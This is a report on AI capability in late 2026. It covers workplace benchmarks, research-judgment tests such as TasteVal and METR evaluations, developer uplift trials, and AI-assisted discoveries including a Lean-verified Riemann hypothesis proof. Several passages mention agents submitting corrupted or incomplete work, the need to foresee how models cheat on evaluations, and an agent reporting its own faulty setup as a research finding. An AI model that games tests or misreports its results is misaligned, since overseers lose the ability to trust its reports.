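Models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the RLI. GDPval measures how often expert graders rate a model's work as good as, or better than, an industry expert's. *JobBench* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) cites official scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The newer GPT-5.5 completed only 6.25% of the RLI projects.

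Part of the difference comes from the kind of work, since GDPval includes many documents and other office tasks, which suit language models better than animation or architecture. Its tasks are also shorter. According to Mazeika and colleagues, RLI projects take people more than twice as long on average as tasks in earlier comparable tests. But success on the RLI doesn't fall with length, so length probably matters less than what the work involves. An agent has more chances to leave something out or contradict itself when a project has several linked files.

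GDPval also supplies the relevant context. In one of its tasks for reporters, the model receives a packet of source material and has to edit it into an article. JobBench, by Li and colleagues, gives agents the stage before that. In its version, the agent receives several years of water-quality data, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency and health surveillance data, and these files may conflict. It has to work out where pollution exceeded the legal thresholds and which communities are at high risk, then prepare the material for publication. The other JobBench tasks are similar, and come from duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI.

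GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on the main JobBench tasks, 44 percentage points below its GDPval score, but the two tests grade work differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable. JobBench also has an easier set of tasks for the same occupations, with fewer conflicts between files and no need to search the web. Scores on that set were 26 to 31 points higher, so the difficulty of finding and reconciling information could account for more than half of the 44-point gap. The rest may come from JobBench's stricter grading, which gives an agent no credit for a conclusion unless every step supporting it is correct.

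Pairwise grading also helps explain GDPval's high scores. An expert who compares two reports can prefer the AI's even if a client would reject both. The RLI counts ties as successes too, but its judges also have to decide whether a client would accept the work. An 83% score also doesn't show how bad the other 17% were, because a slightly duller report and one with a disastrous budget error each count as one loss.

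GDPval's result still matters. Two equally good professionals should each win about as often as the other, and GPT-5.4 did much better than that. A manager who prepares the materials and checks the result could save a lot of time on self-contained office tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* compares GDPval with similar tests, including one for bankers, consultants and lawyers that mixes irrelevant files in with the useful ones. Epoch AI concludes that progress on such tests should accompany economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

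Several newer tests try to include more of the surrounding job. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase, which The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes as a set of multi-week projects with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Zapier, a software company that sells workplace automation, tests office procedures inside small simulated companies in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. It checks whether the simulated company's records are correct afterward and ignores what the agent says about its work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that agents in ORGWorld have to get through a simulated nine-hour workday while responsibilities change and company rules still apply.

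| Test | What the score counts | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks where the AI ties with or beats an expert | 83.0%, GPT-5.4 |
| ORGWorld | Simulated workdays completed | 69.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch Automation Reports (October) | Points on which employees are judged | 65%, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| JobBench | Weighted chains of requirements | 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
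| AutomationBench, personnel tasks | Correct results in company records | 43.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects that meet every requirement | 3%, Claude Fable 5 |

The table's results come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty. Fable 5 had the highest share of requirements met on AA-Briefcase but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, the same pattern as at Epoch. ORGWorld is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a remote employee, but a worker with an independent 69.6% chance of completing each day would complete all five days of a week only about 16% of the time. Only one other model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is known to have completed more than half the days, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

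A score on any of these tests also depends on which occupations its designers chose. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) found that GDPval covered more kinds of work than any of the other 42 tests they examined. Across all the tests, management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, though people do most of both on computers. Skills in dealing with other people were largely missing. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They think tests should concentrate on fields such as chip design and biology, where the best models are worth their price. That makes sense for comparing expensive models, but it would leave out most remote workers, so it is less suited to judging whether AI can replace them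 in general.

### Perception, software and thinking

Not every failure at work is a failure of central cognition. An agent may be unable to see what is wrong with a picture, or unable to operate the program that would fix it. Sorting the reported failures this way gives a rough idea of what causes them, and the last column lists a check that might have prevented each one:

| Failure | Main cause | A check that might have caught it |
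|---|---|---|
| A floor plan doesn't match the client's sketch | Perception | Comparing the rooms and dimensions one by one |
| A voice-over sounds robotic | Perception and the speech tool | Listening to it |
| A file is corrupt, empty or in the wrong format | Use of software | Opening the file again |
| A video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes | Use of software | Reading its length |
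| A house changes appearance between views | Use of software and perception | Comparing the pictures |
| A generated picture replaces a real render | Use of software, then a bad decision | Rereading the brief |
| A chart is too crowded to read | Thinking, perhaps with perception | Asking what the reader needs to know |
| A faulty setup becomes a research finding | Thinking | Reading some of the failed runs |

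The last two failures come from Epoch's tests and the others from the RLI. Many of the visual failures would have been hard for an agent to notice, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble checking their work in architecture, games and web development. Agents succeeded mostly at sound, image generation, writing and simple programming tasks, where a model can produce much of the result directly or by writing code. This pattern fits the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, where most wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

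Agents are also getting better at using software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That still leaves many failures, some of which may come from misreading the screen or planning badly.

But an agent doesn't need good vision to notice that a video is eight seconds long. In the original RLI study, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. The two groups overlap by an unknown amount, so between 36% and 53% of deliverables had at least one of these problems. A careful worker would have caught many of them by opening the files and rereading the brief, even if fixing them took skills the agent lacked. Sorting failures by first cause therefore understates how much poor thinking contributes to them. The usefulness of a separate critic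 also suggests that thinking matters. Harth argued that models lack a specialized way to assess their own ideas. A second agent can partly make up for that, though it can't do much about faults that neither agent can see.

Agents still score low on tests with little visual work, where perception matters less. JobBench agents mostly read documents and data, and the best of them scored below 50%. AutomationBench agents can work with company records through commands instead of finding buttons on a screen, and the best score on personnel tasks was 43%. Mishandled files or commands may explain some of these failures, but the tasks also require central cognition to decide which source to trust, which rule applies and what has been left out.

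On the RLI, perception and software probably account for more than half of the remaining gap, because so many of its projects are visual. On Epoch's tasks and on JobBench, thinking probably accounts for most of it. The studies don't support exact percentages, and the balance is likely to shift as agents stop making simple mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by a definition that excludes most actual jobs. He says its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors. But The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports that an earlier model, Fable 5, succeeded at none of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work from the University of California, Berkeley. No other agent succeeded at any of them either.

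An experiment could measure how many failures come from trouble with perception and software, and how many come from poor decisions about what to do. Each agent would redo the same RLI projects with a human assistant who operates the software as the agent asks and truthfully describes what is on the screen, but offers no advice. The judges would then score the new results. If Fable 5's automation rate rose from 16% to 60%, perception and software would have caused most of its failures. If the rate rose only to 25%, most of the failures would have come from the agent's decisions.

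## Research judgment compared with human experts

An assistant who operated the software for an agent would help it less with a research project, because much of research is deciding what to do next. Research judgment, which many AI researchers call research taste, is harder to train than coding skill, and it is harder to test for much the same reasons.

### Slow feedback and divided experts

In training, a model can make thousands of attempts at a programming problem in a day because a program checks each one in seconds. But a research direction may take years to produce results, which also depend on luck and on the people who carry it out. Nobody learns what the rejected projects would have produced. Kelvin made his assumptions about the source of the Sun's heat in 1862, and physicists worked out how fusion powers the Sun only in the late 1930s, so anyone grading those assumptions would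 have had to wait more than 70 years.

Tests also tend to use tasks that a program can score, because automatic scoring is quick and reusable. METR (2025) gives documentation quality as an example of something a program can't easily score.

Developers could instead reward a model for agreeing with experts, but experts often disagree with each other. Anthropic found this while building TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. At first the ratings predicted other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement improved after the raters discussed their scores and the team kept only the ones they felt sure of. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time.

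Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, matching the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. With only 92 pairs, the 60% could be off by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance, though it probably did worse than the researchers. Even a perfect score would show only that a model's preferences match those of researchers, not that it can predict which projects will succeed. Dropping the pairs the experts disagreed on also removes many of the cases where good judgment would be most valuable.

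### Rating arguments and designing tests

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the disagreement by having experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers can often agree that a particular objection to utilitarianism is relevant or confused, even though they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true. The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several points, including whether it challenges something central and whether the challenge succeeds.

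One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie really does have a moral duty to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a moral belief without sharing it. Another critique objects that the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three experts gave this critique full marks for strength.

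Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique's strength at 0.9. It identified the premise as describing a belief, but still treated the word "ought" inside the belief as decisive. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a conclusion with little thought. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. Models that are stronger overall also rated critiques better, but reasoning before answering usually didn't help, although it has brought large gains in mathematics. This is some evidence that skill on verifiable tasks doesn't automatically carry over to judging arguments.

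Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model's score depends heavily on whether it agrees with her. The team's long critiques were almost always good, so a model could also score well by recognizing their style.

METR (2026) used this dataset when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that extended METR's time horizon measurements and included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments, probably the ones in this dataset. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

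In another task in the update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on whether the researchers found any of the designs useful. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that they found none useful.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgment. The designer has to decide which ability matters, find a task that measures it and not something easier, and foresee how a model might cheat. People get this wrong too. "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper from Apple, included river-crossing puzzles that had no solution and counted models' failures to solve them as failures of reasoning.

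But a count of useful designs is a crude measure. Designs could improve from hopeless to nearly good enough while the count stayed at zero. It is also hard to interpret the count without knowing how often METR's staff would accept a colleague's design, since researchers discard many of their own ideas. And a small number of designs would leave the success rate uncertain. If models submitted 20 and none passed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

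In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved several tasks, including some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

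In observations from September, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

Models look much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separates research decisions from the work of carrying them out. The model under test acts as the "Researcher". It reads the problem, describes an experiment in words, and receives a report of the results. A second agent, the "Coder", writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a model or a person.

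The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, fine-tuning a model, and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, and up to 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees a score on practice data after each submission, but the final score comes from separate data that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then did a task under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is stronger than an average expert's attempt, but with about three people per task, someone else might well have done better.

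The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{computing the model needed to reach score } s}$$

Here $s$ is the final score of whichever attempt ended lower, and the lower attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends at a score that the expert had reached after ten hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the results over six attempts at each task and then over the tasks:

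| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, and the whole interval around that estimate is above 1. The interval is wide because results vary greatly between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks might have given quite a different figure. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

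Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if an expert's last 20 hours of experiments bring only a small improvement. A model with a slightly better method can then reach the expert's final score in half the time without ending up far ahead. A laboratory short of chips would value the saved time, but the faster trend doesn't mean that research quality doubles every three months.

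Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did everything itself, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as its 0.84 with a separate Coder.

Models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training involves chance. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through unless the software had failed. In its pilot experiment for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra similarly mistook the effects of its own faulty setup for a finding.

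In another part of the study, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results in the same project. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple rule, which predicts that the next score will equal the last one, and the most accurate prediction that chance variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until about 2030. A researcher who could predict results well would save computing power by skipping experiments whose outcomes were already clear. Opus 5.5 beat the experts even though models still predict experiments imperfectly, presumably because it could try ideas and drop the ones that scored badly.

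### With and without a score to follow

That reliance on trying things out helps explain why Opus 5.5 could beat experts at choosing experiments while models in METR's update designed poor evaluations. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so a bad idea wastes only some computing and the model can try another. A model that designs an evaluation has no such score. It has to decide what is worth measuring, and better experiments won't make up for a poor choice.

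*TastyBench* uses the term "tactical taste" for what TasteVal measures, and compares it to choosing how to climb a mountain. Choosing which mountain to climb takes a different kind of judgment. For example, more efficient experiments wouldn't have prevented Kelvin's mistake about the Sun.

Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested how much the score matters by making harder versions of four tasks. They hid the practice data and the scoring method, so a model had to work out its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both are large and in the expected direction. If Opus 5.5 also lost half its advantage, it would still roughly match the best experts, even though the experts had the score and the model wouldn't.

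The models responded sensibly to the missing score by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a substitute measure is close to what METR wanted Mythos 5 to do, and Opus 5.0 was better at it than the older Opus 4.5. So the ability seems to be improving, and the two studies' findings probably differ only in degree.

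Original ideas are a harder case. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' submissions by how new they were:

| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Tuned | A known recipe with adjusted settings |
| Composed | A new combination of known parts |
| Modified | A known part with a changed structure |
| Invented | A part that doesn't exist in the literature |

None of the 540 counted as invented. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected experiments, found no inventions either. This isn't good evidence that models only recombine what they have read, because the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With forty hours on one chip, careful recombination may work so well that nobody has a reason to try anything stranger. TasteVal therefore can't show whether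 models are as inventive as experts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report on another test called InnovationEval, answers "No" based on early evidence.

### People working with AI

Trials of people who use AI measure how much time it saves them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

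In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results, alongside the earlier one:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

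Both of the later intervals include zero change, but METR thinks the trial probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

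A trial can miss a large effect if a few tasks are left out. If AI saves a developer 90% of the time on two of ten equally long tasks and none on the rest, the true saving is 18%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will measure no saving. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

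Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but bring back the problem of mistaken beliefs. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value to the worker's team. The median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. The distinction is still useful, because someone who uses AI to write a week's worth of code in an hour works much faster but adds little value if hardly anyone needed the program.

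In November 2026, METR piloted a design in which participants couldn't choose their tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

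The comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also covers a single task with an unusually clear measure of success, since a script can be timed. Fable 5 might help less with choosing a research question. Still, a saving of more than three hours between the models is large, and random assignment makes it more credible than participants' own estimates.

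None of these results measures how close AI is to replacing the people in the trials. If AI removes a fraction $f$ of the time a person spends on a job, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

A speed-up of 1.8 means that $f$ is about 45%, so the person still does 55% of the original hours. Even a tenfold speed-up leaves a tenth of them. The speed-up doesn't measure whether the person is still needed, which depends on what they do in those hours. If they choose experiments and notice when a result is wrong, and the agent can't do either, the work can't go ahead without them. But an employer might manage without them if they only approve decisions that are nearly always right.

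Whether an agent can replace a person depends on how much worse the work gets when that person leaves. An agent can do a lot alone and still not save anyone time. In early 2025, the best models could complete some software tasks that take people an hour, yet developers in METR's study were slower when they used AI on projects they already knew well.

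## Scientific discoveries made with AI

When a person and an AI system make a discovery together, it is hard to tell how much the AI system could have done alone. It helps to ask who chose the problem, who found the key idea, who checked the result and how much the work cost. One advantage of discoveries over tests as evidence is that a model can't have memorized the answer to a question that nobody had answered.

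### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have long had a formula, written li(*x*), that estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that this estimate is always very good. If π(*x*) is the true count, then for every *x* above about 2,657,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

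There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The formula allows an error of about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263. Computers had checked a huge number of cases like this, but they could not check every *x*.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a related result, which two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude.

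The proof develops an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov made in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, where a zero of multiplicity *m* counts *m* times. If someone can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point they want to count, there can be at most 100 such points. A higher multiplicity at the same degree gives a tighter bound. Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers.

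*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's letter announcing the proof, which describes how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real one. This led them to consider theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would serve the same purpose as one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a million lifts if *X* is a trillion. Alpöge gives this suggestion as one of dozens of moments when Claude left him in awe, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

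Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude found much of what made the approach work. OpenAI also deserves some credit, since the letter's timeline begins with a determinant argument that the company announced on October 6. The timeline ends on November 16 with the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. He is right about the guidance, but his second claim is harder to establish, because the guidance may not have been necessary. Someone could test the claim with three copies of a model trained before the proof came out. The first would receive only the statement of the problem, the second would also receive the toy version, and the third would receive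 everything Alpöge had worked out by the middle of October. If only the third succeeded, that would be good evidence for Marcus's claim.

Nobody had to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for the result. The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a proof has to spell out every step so that a small program, called a kernel, can check it. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

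1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check guards against a program that defines "prime" or "zero" oddly and then proves something trivial, and the fourth guards against a bug in Lean itself. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, a group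 at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which passed the same kinds of checks.

Lean has confirmed that the theorem is true, but understanding why is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its November 22 draft reduced the hypothesis to 13 further statements without fully proving any of them.

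A Lean check also covers only the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The three researchers found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written proof published with it, so the Lean check was not a reason to trust the written proof.

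### The cheapest network

Alpöge gave substantial guidance, but in another case from the same week people did much less. Suppose a company wants to connect four towns by cable. Linking A to B costs 1, B to C costs 2, A to C costs 3, and C to D costs 4. The cheapest network that reaches every town links A to B, B to C, and C to D, and costs 7. Computer scientists call this a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find one is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive and keep each link that joins two towns the network doesn't yet connect.

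Sorting the links takes longer than reading them, so for decades researchers looked for a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They found one that makes random choices. Without randomness, the best known running time included an extra factor, the inverse of the Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. Whether anyone could remove this factor was a famous question, though removing it makes almost no practical difference. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

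On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song answered it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort settings) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Their statement about the AI's role is easy to believe, because researchers rarely give away credit for the main ideas of a paper this important.

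People were still useful for checking and writing, but AI systems are taking on parts of that work too. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related network problem that cites the new algorithm, acknowledges AI help with the writing and comes with Lean files for its results. In August, Claude agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean so that a computer could check it. They worked for eleven days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this wasn't a discovery, but it was a very long piece of careful work.

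### An attack on a signature scheme

A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Large quantum computers would break the signatures in common use today, so the US government has been running a competition for replacements. It publishes the candidates so that cryptographers will attack them. One candidate, HAWK, hides a simple grid of points in many dimensions behind a confusing description, and only the key holder knows how to recover the simple grid. HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

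*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so if breaking a key took $2^{128}$ steps before, halving its strength reduces that to $2^{64}$, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works, because they had as much reason as anyone to look for a mistake in it. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real messages at risk.

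The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. That would pay one expert for about 12 weeks at $200 an hour, and many experts had already examined the scheme for far longer in total, though not full time. $100,000 is a low price for a government to learn that the scheme it is about to use to protect its communications is flawed. But that figure covers only one successful attempt. If ten such attempts on ten different schemes found one real weakness, finding it would have cost $1 million.

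### Four more results in mathematics

AI systems settled several other well-known problems in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. He thought the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, any such formula that passes a certain test at every point can be undone by another formula of the same kind. In July 2026, Alpöge gave the problem to Claude Fable 5 at the suggestion of the mathematician Akhil Mathew, and the model found a counterexample (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian Magazine). Anyone can check it by confirming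 that the formula passes the test and sends two different inputs to the same output, which means that nothing can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that nobody was likely to find it by brute force.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures. In early December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that resolves the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The Spanish blog *Matemáticas y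 sus fronteras* explains that the paper builds an operator that doesn't.

| Problem | Who proposed it to the AI | Who found the main idea | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, and many people running checks |
| Minimum spanning trees | Khanna, Putterman and Song | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors |
| HAWK | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, with one researcher | HAWK's designers, who withdrew it |
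| Unit distances | OpenAI | An internal model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew, through Alpöge | Claude Fable 5 | Several independent mathematicians |
| Local smoothing | OpenAI | OpenAI's models | Lean |
| Invariant subspaces | Anthropic | An internal model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

The second column lists only people and companies. Other mathematicians had posed most of these questions long before, so the people who gave them to the AI didn't have to work out that they were worth asking.

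### Hypotheses that need a laboratory

Researchers have to test biological hypotheses with experiments, because no software can verify them the way Lean verifies mathematical proofs. The result of an experiment may depend on the particular cells, the dose or a mistake in the analysis. AI systems can propose hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them, so it's important to separate what experiments have confirmed from what a system has only suggested.

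*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that resembles the loop Gwern proposed for making models daydream. Some copies of Gemini 2.0 suggest hypotheses and others criticize them. The hypotheses then compete in a tournament, and the system revises the winners. When asked for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, the system suggested KIRA6, among others. KIRA6 slowed the growth of leukemia cells in the laboratory at low doses, but most compounds that do this never become treatments.

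In a better-known case, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. After years of experiments, they found that the DNA makes its own shell and picks up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist the same question. Two days later, its top hypothesis was the one they had confirmed.

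New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) pointed out that the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, and that the system had access to that paper. The system could therefore have copied that part, which had seemed impossible. The remaining step was useful, but much smaller than the years of work suggest. The article also quoted an outside scientist who said there was nothing new about the drugs the co-scientist had proposed for liver scarring, because researchers already knew that they reduced it.

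FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gave its system more of the research cycle. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe how it looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness:

1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris.
2. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested some of them on cells.
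3. It analyzed the data, found that one drug had worked, and proposed an experiment to find out why.
4. It used the results to suggest more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, another eye disease.

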